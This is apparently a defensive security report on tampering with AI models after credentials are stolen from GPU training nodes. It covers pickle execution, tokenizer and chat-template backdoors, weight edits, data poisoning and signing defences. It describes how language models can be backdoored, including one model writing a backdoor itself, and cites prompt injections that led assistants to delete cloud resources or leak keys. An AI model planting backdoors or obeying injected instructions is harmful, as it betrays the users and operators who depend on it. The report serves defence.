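A file in the pickle format can run a program on any machine that loads it. A thief who replaced one could get from one of the example company's training nodes to all 40 inference nodes and read customers' requests. The other training nodes are at risk too, because a job that restarts after a failure loads its latest checkpoint. PyTorch's newer defaults block most of this, but other loading tools may not.

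Microsoft AI researchers accidentally gave the public write access to their image-recognition models when they shared a signed storage link on GitHub for downloading them. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link covered the whole storage account and let anyone who had it read, overwrite and delete files. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and secret keys. The models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have added code to all of them, and people who trusted Microsoft's repository would have run it.

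The link first appeared in July 2020. When it expired in October 2021, someone extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data (Fortune, 2023). Wiz says an attacker could have done the tampering but reports no sign that anyone did. Such links are hard to track because the user's own browser creates the signature and Azure, Microsoft's cloud, keeps no record of it. To cancel one, the owner has to replace the account's key, which also cancels every other link signed with that key.

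Machines also run other files from storage. In 2025, Orca Security, a cloud security company, showed that Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training and running models, kept the scripts for its jobs in an ordinary storage account. Orca created a test user who could only read and write files in that account. The user replaced a script, and the next scheduled job ran the new version, which printed a secret from the service's key store into a log that the user could read. A setting that was on by default also let the script act as the person who had created the machine. In Orca's test, that person owned the whole Azure subscription, so the test user could become an owner too.

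Microsoft replied that it intended this behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machines. It still changed the service to run jobs from a snapshot of the code, so later edits in storage no longer affect jobs already scheduled. Microsoft described the risk accurately, but an administrator who lets a colleague edit files is unlikely to expect that the colleague can then run programs as someone else. It is safer to assume that anyone who can write to a model bucket can run programs on the machines that load from it.

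### The conversion bot at Hugging Face

To move its users away from pickle, Hugging Face developed the safetensors format and offered a service that converted older models. When a user entered a repository's name, the service loaded the pickle file, saved the weights as safetensors, and proposed the change to the repository's owner through an official account, SFconvertbot. But loading the file also ran any code inside it. In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over the conversion service. The service's conversion code came from the safetensors project, and an audit of the safetensors library by Trail of Bits (2023) had already listed a code-execution flaw in a PyTorch conversion utility.

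The conversion bot's token was stored in an environment variable. An attacker who obtained it could have used the bot's trusted account to propose a replacement model to any repository on the site. Anyone could request the conversion of a public model, so an unsolicited proposal would not have looked strange to the owner. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. One of the Google models was downloaded 3.8 million times in a month.

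The owner still had to accept the change, but had no easy way to judge it. With a change to code, the owner can read the altered lines, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and looking at them doesn't show whether the new file does the same thing as the old one.

HiddenLayer confirmed that its code ran on the real service and could contact an outside server, then stopped without taking the token. It asked whether somebody else might have hijacked the service earlier but offered no evidence that anyone had.

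### Tokenizers and templates

A language model reads and writes numbered pieces of text called tokens. A file called the tokenizer lists the text each number stands for. If an attacker changes one entry, the model produces the same numbers as before, but users and connected programs receive different text.

In *Tokenizer Tampering* (2026), published by HiddenLayer, Divyanshu tried this on a model that could operate other programs. One altered entry sent every web address the model wrote through another server. Another turned a command that lists files into one that deletes a file. A third added an extra action to each one the model took, sending the machine's environment variables, including cloud keys, to an attacker. Someone who steals one storage credential could therefore collect many more by editing a text file. Fine-tuning the model doesn't undo the edit, because it leaves the tokenizer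 unchanged.

An attacker can also put a backdoor in a model's chat template. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted hidden instructions before the message. The models' average accuracy on factual questions then fell from 90% to 15%, though they performed normally without the phrase. Filters that screen users' messages couldn't catch the instructions because they came from the template. Hugging Face's automatic scans didn't flag the files either.

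Anyone who compares an altered file with the original can spot these changes quickly. Before HiddenLayer's study, NVIDIA warned that tokenizers are plain text and easy to edit, but noted that they rarely change, so any difference should be explained. Templates also vary little, with Fogel and colleagues counting only 3,130 distinct ones among more than 1.8 million Hugging Face files in GGUF, a common single-file model format. According to Divyanshu, however, companies don't usually verify the tokenizer.

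### Altered weights

An attacker with little skill could replace the model with a worse one, but customers would soon complain. A backdoor is more useful to a patient attacker. For years, researchers have planted backdoors by editing weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the methods from RIPPLe, an early technique designed to survive later fine-tuning, to BadEdit, which edits selected layers so that a trigger produces a chosen output.

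General-purpose language models can now do some of this work. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five models the weights of three small neural networks and a written description of the backdoor to add. The models could not run the networks or see any training examples. All five succeeded with the simplest network, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded with all three.

The largest of the three networks was a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorted news articles by topic. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.02% of the weights in one version, and the altered model labeled every test article containing the trigger word as sports. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a difference of 22 articles out of 7,600. A company that tests accuracy before each release would probably attribute such a small drop to chance.

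Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used a more conventional method on 18 models. In Microsoft's 2.78-billion-parameter Phi-2, Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the weights, or roughly 5,600 numbers, in five and a half minutes. The model then printed a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edit didn't change the model's most likely next token at any position tested. An edit to the much smaller GPT-2 disturbed its normal output far more, so a thief can't count on an edit having so little effect on ordinary prompts.

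These results don't show that a thief could make a 70-billion-parameter assistant do something complicated and harmful on command. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) notes that models with earlier backdoors of this kind often began by agreeing to a harmful request and then refused it. Tanveer got some models to write text formatted as a command to another program, but didn't test whether any program would carry it out. Backdoors that produce a fixed word or label are well established, but reliable control over longer behaviour is less so.

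### Poisoned training data

A thief can also alter the training data for the next model instead of tampering with the current one. The same stolen credentials may be enough, because AWS's example role for training lets a job overwrite its own input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measures how much poisoned data a backdoor requires. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger.

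For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the percentage. This held when they fine-tuned models, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

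The attacker in the study plants documents on the public web and can't control how many end up in the dataset. A thief with write access to the bucket can add as many as they like, so the result matters to the example company mainly because such a small change is hard to find. The backdoors in the study were also simple. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them, and the team didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that normally follows.

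In one attack, researchers got training data without stealing credentials. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* described in 2024 how six AWS services created buckets with predictable names, four of them based on the customer's account number and region. No two AWS customers can use the same bucket name, so an attacker could create the bucket first and give the victim access to it. When the victim first used the service in that region, it would store its files in the attacker's bucket. For SageMaker Canvas, a tool for training models without programming, those files included training data, which the attacker could read and alter.

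AWS fixed the SageMaker problem in March 2024 and finished the remaining fixes that June. It promised to contact any affected customers, and Aqua reports no known victims. Open-source tools that name buckets the same way may still have the problem. A company can protect itself with a permission rule that lets its jobs write only to buckets in its own account.

### What have attackers actually done?

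Researchers found the weaknesses at Microsoft, Hugging Face and AWS, and none of them reports a real attacker using one to alter a model. VentureBeat's article on ShadowRay reports no case of model tampering either, though it can give that impression by saying the stolen access could let attackers infect models during training or override existing ones.

In July 2026, intruders at Hugging Face had far more access than a single node's credentials would give, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

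The closest real case is a 2025 attack on Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. According to NHI Mgmt Group, the attacker used a build system's overly permissive token to insert a prompt instructing the assistant to delete files and AWS resources. The attacker changed a software extension, not the model's weights, and the token didn't come from a GPU node.

There is no public case of a stolen GPU-node credential leading to altered weights in use. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that never checks its models probably wouldn't notice. But attackers also have reason to prefer using the same access for mining or reselling, which make money immediately, while a backdoor is useful only if the attacker has a particular target in mind. The companies most at risk are probably those whose models write code for others or operate valuable systems.

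### Can a company find a backdoor in the weights?

Scanning a model's weights for a backdoor isn't yet reliable enough to decide whether the model is safe. Tanveer's scanner correctly classified four of five altered models as backdoored, but it marked the fifth and all 17 clean ones as suspicious. Because it cleared none of the 22 models, a company that relied on it would have to investigate every model it owned.

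*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) got better results by comparing each fine-tuned model with a trusted original. A script summarised the differences on one page, and a language model judged whether they included a change nobody had asked for. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

The method found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves. It also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character in a web address. When the language model was instead given the differences between the two models' outputs on six example tasks, it caught 46 of the 47, so running the model worked at least as well as reading its weights. Nearly all the tests used a model with 270 million parameters, and Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method.

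Bulut's method is for a company that receives a model from a supplier and can't be sure what the model should contain. The example company has an easier problem because it trained the model itself. It only has to check whether the file in the bucket is still the one it approved, which it can do without understanding the weights.

### Safetensors and pinned hashes

If Microsoft's models had been in the safetensors format, a stranger with the link couldn't have hidden a program in the weights files, but could still have changed the weight values. The edits by Wang and colleagues would fit into a safetensors file without any sign of tampering. Divyanshu's tokenizer changes also work on models in this format, because the tokenizer is a separate file.

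A company can detect any change to a model file by using a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a different hash. When the company approves a model, it can pin the hash by writing it into the settings that specify what the inference nodes load. Each node then calculates the hash of the file it has downloaded and loads the file only if that hash matches the pinned one.

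The company must keep the pinned hash where the thief can't write. If the hash is in the bucket beside the model, the thief can replace both. The pin has to cover the tokenizer, templates, configuration and code as well as the weights. Kliukovkin proposes pinning a list of the hashes of every file in the model's folder.

The example company's nodes currently load whichever model version is newest. If the company pinned the version, somebody would have to update the settings at each release, but putting a file into the bucket would no longer be enough to put it into service.

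Kliukovkin found that calculating the hash during the download adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so speed is no reason to skip the check. Calculating it in a separate step afterwards can add up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

A company can also package the model as a container image, which Kubernetes can already request by its hash. The first download can take up to twice as long as an ordinary one, but the node keeps a copy of the image, so later starts are much faster. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, starting another copy of the server took 11.7 seconds with the image already on the node, compared with 40.7 minutes when the server had to download the model from a bucket again.

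After a model is checked at download, another container in the same pod can still alter it if that container can write to the model's folder. If only the server program restarts, it loads the copy already on the node without checking it again. Giving the server read-only access to the folder helps, but the administrator also has to keep other containers from writing there.

### Versioning and write-once storage

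Pinning stops the nodes from loading an altered model, but it doesn't stop a thief from overwriting the original file. If that happened, the inference nodes would fail to start and customers would get no answers, so the company also has to protect it.

With versioning turned on, the storage service keeps the old copy when somebody overwrites a file, so the company can restore it and see when the change happened. A thief who also has permission to delete old versions can still destroy them. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking changes to a stored file, and its deletion, before a set date. Orca recommends both measures for the scripts in Azure Machine Learning.

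Neither measure determines which file a node loads. On AWS, write-once storage locks each version of a file separately, so a thief can still upload a new version under the same name. A node that requests the file by name alone gets the thief's version. Write-once storage works much better with a pin, because the pin makes nodes reject the thief's file and the storage preserves the original.

A company can limit locking to its released models and the datasets it has approved for training. Locking everything would be expensive, because training jobs save many large checkpoints that nobody needs for long.

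### Who signs the model, and who checks?

A pinned hash works well inside one company. If other companies also load the model, a digital signature lets them confirm who approved it. *Sentry* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the publisher's software signs the file's hash with a private key and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

The signing key must not be on a training node. If it were, an attacker on that node could alter the model and sign the result, and every later check would pass. A separate release system should hold the key and sign a model only after the company has tested it. That system must also confirm that the file it signs is the one the company tested, since an attacker could swap the file between testing and signing.

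Sigstore, an open-source signing system, can work without a long-lived key that a thief could steal. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that the publisher proves its identity through a login service and receives a short-lived certificate for signing, and a public log records the signature. But if a training job can log in to Sigstore, a thief who controls the job can sign files under the job's identity. The inference nodes should therefore accept only signatures from the release system, even if other signatures are valid.

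The machine that loads the model has to check the signature, because an earlier check can miss a later change. Companies often skip this step. Kliukovkin notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that the companies serving them still have to set up the check by hand. The machine should refuse a model that fails the check and get its list of accepted signers from settings that no training job can change.

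According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), companies commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave templates and other small files open to change. Signing the whole release and checking all of it at load time prevented the attack studied in the paper.

An attacker with write access can replace the current model with an older release, even if every file is signed. The old signature is still valid, so the nodes would accept a model that the company had withdrawn because of a known weakness. Pinning the nodes to the exact current version prevents this, which is a good reason to use both pins and signatures.

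A signature can't show that the company was right to approve the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current checks concentrate on the finished model and neglect the software and data used to build it. If a thief poisons the training data, the release system will sign the backdoored model as usual. The company therefore has to record the hashes of its datasets when it approves them and have each training job check the datasets against those hashes before it starts. This wouldn't catch documents poisoned before the company collected them.

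## How does MITRE ATLAS classify the theft?

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The closest entry to the theft of credentials from a GPU node is AML.T0055, "Unsecured Credentials", which describes an intruder searching a compromised machine for badly stored secrets. A Hugging Face token saved in a file fits it well. An instance role's temporary credentials fit less well, because they aren't badly stored, and a token forged with a stolen signing key doesn't fit at all.

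### ATLAS and ATT&CK

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computers and networks in general. MITRE started ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and others as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and relaunched it under the new name in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE (2021) explains in its launch note that 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

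A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A case study breaks one attack down into the techniques involved. *MITRE ATLAS*, a copy of the May 2026 release, lists 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies. Some of the case studies are exercises by researchers, although CyberDefenders describes the collection as real attacks on real systems.

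Since September 2025, ATLAS has also given each technique a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence for the technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A technique needs only one incident to be classed as "realized", so the level doesn't measure how common the technique is. A lower level may only mean that MITRE hasn't recorded a real case yet. The data for the July 2026 release of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) still lists the use of stolen application tokens as "demonstrated", although in April SentinelLABS had found the PCPJack worm, which uses stolen service-account tokens to get into other pods.

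Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so citations of an entry should include its release.

### What AML.T0055 covers

In the July 2026 release, AML.T0055 covers searching compromised systems for "insecurely stored credentials". MITRE gives plain text files, environment variables and private keys as example locations. The technique belongs to the credential access tactic, has the maturity level "realized", and corresponds to T1552 in ATT&CK. MITRE assigns it to the "Enterprise" platform, together with ordinary techniques such as phishing, whereas prompt injection belongs to the platforms for generative and agentic AI. MITRE thus treats the theft as a general computer-security problem that also affects AI systems.

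The ATLAS definition is almost the same as the ATT&CK definition in MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), but it adds environment variables. This matters for GPU nodes because training jobs commonly receive their secrets through them.

T1552 is more detailed than its ATLAS counterpart. Y-Security's *T1552 Unsecured Credentials* (2020) lists eight sub-techniques, and four of them describe most thefts from GPU nodes.

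| Sub-technique of T1552 | What it covers on a GPU node |
|---|---|
| Credentials in Files (T1552.001) | A Hugging Face token in the home directory, a storage key in a configuration file |
| Private Keys (T1552.004) | SSH keys, signing keys |
| Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) | The instance role's temporary credentials |
| Container API (T1552.007) | Kubernetes Secrets that an intruder requests through the cluster's control interface |

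A fifth, for shell history, applies where researchers type commands on the node by hand. The other three concern Windows settings and chat messages.

The sub-technique for files already describes cloud machines in some detail. The Credentials in Files page of MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), last changed in September 2026, lists malware that searched for SSH keys, Docker logins and Kubernetes tokens. It also lists a tool belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, that checks more than 50 file locations for credentials.

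ATT&CK has no sub-technique for environment variables, and MITRE has classified thefts from them inconsistently. It lists the attack tool Pacu, which can search the environment variables of build jobs, under the parent technique, T1552. The Shai-Hulud malware also collected environment variables, but MITRE lists that theft under Credentials in Files. Two analysts could therefore assign different technique numbers to the same theft from a training job.

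### The cases behind the "realized" rating

PromptRiskDB's *Unsecured Credentials*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry from May 2026, lists seven linked case studies, four marked as incidents and three as exercises. Only ShadowRay, the campaign against open Ray clusters, took place on machines like the example company's training nodes.

LLMjacking is the other case in which criminals clearly used stolen credentials to make money, but the credentials Sysdig traced came from a website's server. These two cases are enough to justify the "realized" rating.

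The remaining two incidents are weaker evidence. In the attack on the Amazon Q coding assistant, the inserted prompt instructed the assistant to find the AWS logins saved on a programmer's machine and use them to delete cloud resources. The prompt reached users in an official release, but AWS said a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The other incident involves Skynet, malware that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files. Skynet collected files from the machine but only printed them on the screen. It was apparently an unfinished prototype, and PromptRiskDB lists no victim.

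One of the exercises involved MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn mathematical questions into Python code, which it then ran. In January 2023, a visitor with no account on the machine and no stolen password wrote questions that made it run other code, and reached the API key in the server's environment variables. If the example company lets its model run code to answer customers, a customer could try the same attack on the inference server, whose environment variables might contain its storage credentials.

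In another exercise, Invariant Labs hid instructions in a tool's description, telling AI agents to read credential files and pass on their contents. In the third, a researcher set up fake company accounts on Hugging Face. Employees of the real companies asked to join and uploaded models, which the researcher could then replace. This is a good example of model tampering, but the researcher got write access by deception, without stealing a token from a machine.

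None of the seven cases is from 2026, so the list omits the LiteLLM attack, which took place two months before the May release. A defender who relied on this list alone would miss malicious Python packages, which are a more likely danger to a well-configured cluster than an open dashboard is.

PromptRiskDB's copy also lists no mitigations, MITRE's term for recommended defences. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through artifacts, the digital objects that both involve, such as files or logins. In August 2026, the D3FEND entry for AML.T0055, *Unsecured Credentials*, had no artifacts and therefore listed no defences.

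T1552, which lists eleven mitigations, is more useful here. Two involve limiting access to the metadata service, and another involves searching for exposed credentials before an attacker finds them. At least three apply only to Windows, so administrators of Linux GPU nodes can skip them.

### An attack on the example company, step by step

Suppose an attacker uses a malicious package to steal a training job's storage credentials, copies the company's model and then replaces the original. The table gives a reasonable ATLAS technique for each step, with its tactic in brackets.

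| Step | ATLAS technique | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A training job installs the package | AI Supply Chain Compromise (initial access) | A package or version that nobody approved |
| The package's code runs in the job | User Execution (execution) | An unexpected program or outside connection |
| The code collects the storage credentials | Unsecured Credentials (credential access) | An unusual program reading credential files, or a pod contacting the metadata service |
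| The attacker checks what the credentials open | Cloud Service Discovery (discovery) | Refused requests, or requests to services the job never uses |
| The attacker opens the bucket from another computer | Valid Accounts (initial access, privilege escalation) | The job's identity at an unfamiliar network address |
| The attacker copies the model | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (exfiltration) | A large download to an outside address |
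| The attacker alters the weights and overwrites the released model | Manipulate AI Model (AI attack staging, persistence) | A new version of the file when no release was due |
| The inference nodes load the altered model | Erode AI Model Integrity (impact) | A hash that differs from the approved one |

The third step is the hardest to detect because a program already has its own environment variables in memory, so malicious code inside the training job can read them without opening a file. MITRE suggests watching for programs that read a container's secrets but are unrelated to the container's normal work. This could catch an intruder who starts a separate tool to search for secrets, but it would probably miss a malicious package, which runs as part of the training program.

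For credentials in files, MITRE also suggests looking for a program that reads a credential file and then contacts the metadata service. But AWS's own software library does much the same whenever it finds no key in the home directory. On a cluster that uses instance roles, a rule based on this pattern could raise an alarm at the start of every job unless the company excludes the programs it expects to behave this way.

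Later steps leave better evidence because they involve requests to the storage service. An attacker who controls only the node can't erase the cloud provider's record of those requests. To get that record, the company has to turn on logging for individual files, which cloud providers often leave off by default.

The fifth step could also fit Use Alternate Authentication Material, an ATLAS technique with a sub-technique for stolen application access tokens. MITRE places this technique under lateral movement, the tactic of getting from one system to another. It arguably describes a stolen service-account token better than Valid Accounts does, though Valid Accounts seems more natural for a permanent storage key. An incident record should therefore name the type of credential as well as the technique.

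MITRE lists Manipulate AI Model under persistence as well as AI attack staging, which makes sense because the altered file remains after the intruder loses access. If that file also runs code, the sequence in the table restarts at the second step on each inference node that loads it.

### Are a role's credentials "unsecured"?

On a strict reading, AML.T0055 doesn't cover an instance role's credentials, because the metadata service provides them by design. An intruder who requests them isn't exploiting an employee's mistake in storing them.

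ATT&CK treats credentials taken from the metadata service as unsecured, listing the service as a sub-technique of T1552. MITRE evidently counts a credential as unsecured if an intruder on the machine can collect it without bypassing further protection. This rule is sensible because the intruder gains the same access whether the credential comes from a file or the metadata service, and it justifies using AML.T0055 for stolen role credentials.

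The name can still lead a company to the wrong remedy. A manager who reads "unsecured credentials" in an incident report may have staff move all secrets into a secure store. That would help with a token in a home directory, but the role's credentials would be as easy to collect as before. To protect those, the company would need to block pods from the metadata service and narrow the role's permissions. Citing T1552.005 in the report makes the cause much clearer.

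Kubernetes deliberately puts a pod's service-account token in a file that the pod can read, so Credentials in Files again describes the theft correctly but may wrongly suggest that somebody was careless.

The definition also describes an attacker who has already compromised the system. The Capital One intruder and the agents at Hugging Face both got credentials without first running code on the machine. AML.T0055 is still the nearest match for both, but a team that looks for credential theft only on machines with signs of an intruder would find such thefts late or not at all.

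### Forged tokens

Stealing a signing key fits AML.T0055 if the key was stored somewhere readable, and the exact ATT&CK sub-technique is Private Keys. Using the key to forge new tokens doesn't fit AML.T0055, because those tokens were never stored on the victim's machines.

MITRE has already classified a similar attack in ATT&CK. In 2025, attackers broke into servers running Microsoft SharePoint and stole cryptographic keys from configuration files, which let them forge tokens that the servers accepted. MITRE lists the key theft under Credentials in Files. ATT&CK has a separate technique, Forge Web Credentials, for the forgery.

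Recording the two steps separately affects how staff respond. If the theft is recorded only as "tokens were stolen", they may cancel every token they know of and leave the signing key in use.

### Do GPU nodes need a category of their own?

MITRE has already added narrower credential techniques for AI. It created AML.T0055 and the credential access tactic on the same day in October 2023, and by July 2026 the tactic had seven techniques. Two of these, from September 2025, concern language models and AI agents, and both have the level "demonstrated".

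In RAG Credential Harvesting, an attacker gets passwords by asking a language model for them. With RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, the model looks up documents before it answers, and it may repeat a password that somebody left in one of them. The technique deserves its own entry because the attacker never opens a file and a defender would have to look for the theft in the model's conversations.

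The case for a separate technique is weaker for Credentials from AI Agent Configuration. It covers the keys that an agent needs for its tools, which companies often keep in configuration files. AML.T0055 and Credentials in Files already describe an intruder reading such a file. If the example company ran an agent on a GPU node, all three entries would apply to the theft of the agent's key, and incident counts for each technique would depend on which entry each analyst chose.

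In June 2026, MITRE added a sub-technique for using stolen browser cookies, which can let a thief into an agent's control panel without a password. MITRE places it under lateral movement because it covers using the cookie after the theft. The sub-technique could apply to an experiment tracker's web page, but a training job normally has no browser, so it has no such cookie to steal.

Adding a category for GPU nodes could remind defenders to check for Hugging Face tokens with write access, which general lists of credentials may leave out. MITRE could also link the category to cases such as LiteLLM and to defences such as separate roles for training and inference.

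But it would have the same weakness as the entry for agent configuration. An intruder steals a storage key from a GPU node the same way as from a web server. The keys differ in what they give access to, and ATLAS already covers the tampering that may follow, under Manipulate AI Model and Poison Training Data. MITRE could provide most of the benefits by adding the missing cases and mitigations to AML.T0055.

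Most security teams will find it easier to use ATT&CK directly, because many of their tools already label alerts with its technique numbers. AWS used ATT&CK directly in its own catalogue of cloud attacks, where *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) repeats the T1552 definition and lists AWS among the platforms it applies to. ATT&CK is also starting to overlap more with ATLAS. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, expanded its coverage of techniques that target or use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

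The most useful record of a theft from a GPU node combines ATT&CK and ATLAS. The example company could record the theft of the role's credentials as T1552.005 and the overwritten file as Manipulate AI Model. It could add AML.T0055 so that people searching by ATLAS number also find the incident.

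## Which measures leave less to steal?

A training job needs credentials for as long as it runs, so the example company can't remove all of them from its GPU nodes. It can remove the ones the job doesn't use and replace permanent keys with credentials that expire and grant less access. Each measure has a drawback, and none prevents malicious code inside a job from using the access the job has at that moment.

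### How common are permanent keys?

Many cloud accounts still have years-old keys. In Datadog's data from September 2026, 29% of Google Cloud service accounts had a key more than three years old, up from about 17% in 2023. The AWS figure was similar. On Azure, the share has fallen from about 17% in 2024 to about 13%. These percentages cover only accounts with an active key, so they don't show how many companies use such keys at all.

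Most keys on AWS and Google Cloud are more than a year old. SecurityBrief Australia's *Cloud security advances as ageing credentials put firms at risk* (2025) gives Datadog's 2025 figures as 59% for AWS, 55% for Google Cloud and 40% for Azure. Datadog's 2026 edition instead reports how many accounts have keys from the past year, which implies about 57%, 59% and 34% if Datadog counted the same way both times. Only Azure's customers seem to be making real progress.

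The use of hosted AI models has created more permanent keys. Datadog found that nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini had long-lived API keys for it, compared with 17% of those using Amazon Bedrock. Azure creates permanent keys for each new AI resource by default, and 97% of organisations on Azure keep that setting.

Build systems have moved away from stored keys faster, at least on AWS. Among organisations that connect the build service GitHub Actions to AWS, 54% now do so entirely without stored keys, up from 37% in 2024. The figures for Google Cloud and Azure are 22% and 5%. Build jobs run unattended, as training jobs do, so the AWS figure suggests many companies could manage without stored keys on GPU nodes too.

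### Workload identity in place of stored keys

With workload identity, a job proves what it is and receives temporary credentials in return. Kubernetes gives the pod a signed token that names the pod's service account and the service that should accept the token. The job's software sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the token's contents with a rule an administrator has written, such as one that lets the training job use the training role. If they match, the provider returns temporary credentials, and the software repeats the exchange before they expire. Nobody has to paste a key into the job's settings, so no key can end up in an image or a notebook by mistake.

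*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour.

An hour is still ample time for malicious code already in the job. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstruct an attack from the records of Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. A malicious package arrived in an inference pod, and 86 seconds later the pod's identity credentials had left the cluster. The attacker exploited no software flaw and didn't escape the container. The request for credentials looked the same as a legitimate one.

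Workload identity also requires administrators to create an identity for each kind of job and delete it when it is no longer needed. Sharma and Sedai report that 51% of the workload identities they observed in production were completely inactive. An inactive identity still holds permissions, which nobody is using or watching.

Kubernetes also gives every pod a token for the cluster's control interface unless an administrator disables this. Everywan's *136 keys in one object* recommends disabling it for pods that don't need the token. A typical training script never contacts the control interface, and workload identity can use a separate token, so the example company would lose little by doing this.

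### One role per job, and another for publishing

Workload identity helps much less if every job receives the same broad role. Besides separating training from inference, the company should give each training job its own role, or at least its own folder, because the jobs use different data. An administrator can avoid writing a new policy for every run by using a template that fills in the job's name.

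NVIDIA's toolkit is designed to let ordinary containers use a GPU, so Sharma and Sedai seem to overstate the case when they say that GPU nodes run containers with full access to the machine "by architectural necessity". But where an administrator has granted full access, an intruder can collect the credentials of every pod on the node even if the pods have separate roles, so the company should put only one job on each node.

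The finished model still has to be copied from the training job's folder to the location the inference nodes load it from. If the training job can write to that location, malicious code in the job can too. The company can instead give write permission to a publishing step on a small separate machine without a GPU. This machine copies the approved files, signs them and sets which version the inference nodes load.

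Testing a model with 70 billion parameters requires GPUs. The company can run the tests on a separate node from the machine that publishes models, under a role that can read the candidate model and report the results but can't publish anything. The publishing machine should copy the model's files without loading them, because loading a malicious pickle file could run code on the only machine allowed to change released models.

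This arrangement adds some delay to each release. It also can't catch weights that malicious code altered before the training job handed them over, if the altered model passes its tests.

The publishing machine also becomes a more attractive target. The Python package index PyPI, which lets build systems publish without stored keys, warns that weaknesses in an authorised workflow "can be equivalent to credential compromise". LiteLLM's build system is probably an example, since it had the publishing credentials and installed a compromised security scanner. The example company's publishing machine should therefore run very little software, and none of the training libraries.

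### Narrower Hugging Face tokens, or none

The example company uses the hub only to download one gated model, so its GPU nodes don't need a Hugging Face token. An administrator can download the model once, check it and save a copy in the company's bucket. Training jobs can then read the copy through their role. The company has to keep the copy up to date and make sure the model's licence allows storing it this way.

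A team that changes models every week may find this impractical. Hugging Face suggests that such teams use a fine-grained token that can read only the gated model they need. Organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans can also require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token before it works on their repositories. Since June 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to create service accounts, which belong to the organisation and can use only fine-grained tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*. A job that uses a service account doesn't break when the engineer who set it up leaves, but a thief can still use a stolen token until somebody revokes it.

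The hub's one-hour tokens were designed for build services but may also suit some GPU jobs. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains that the hub accepts proof of identity from any provider that follows the OpenID Connect standard, including AWS, Google Cloud and a company's own identity system. A training job with a workload identity could therefore exchange proof of that identity for a hub token.

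These one-hour tokens come in two kinds. One is read-only and covers public gated models that its owner has permission to download, but not private models. The other gives write access to a single repository. The read-only kind would suit the example company's training job. An inference node that loads a private model from the hub would need the second kind, which can also change the repository. For that node, a permanent token that can only read that one model may be safer.

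Hugging Face's enterprise customers can also have a company server request tokens on behalf of the organisation's members. These tokens last eight hours by default, and administrators can extend that to 30 days. The server can request read-only access, but it can't limit a token to one model. Anyone who steals the server's secret can issue tokens for any member, so the company must keep that secret off its GPU nodes.

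### Fetching secrets when a job needs them

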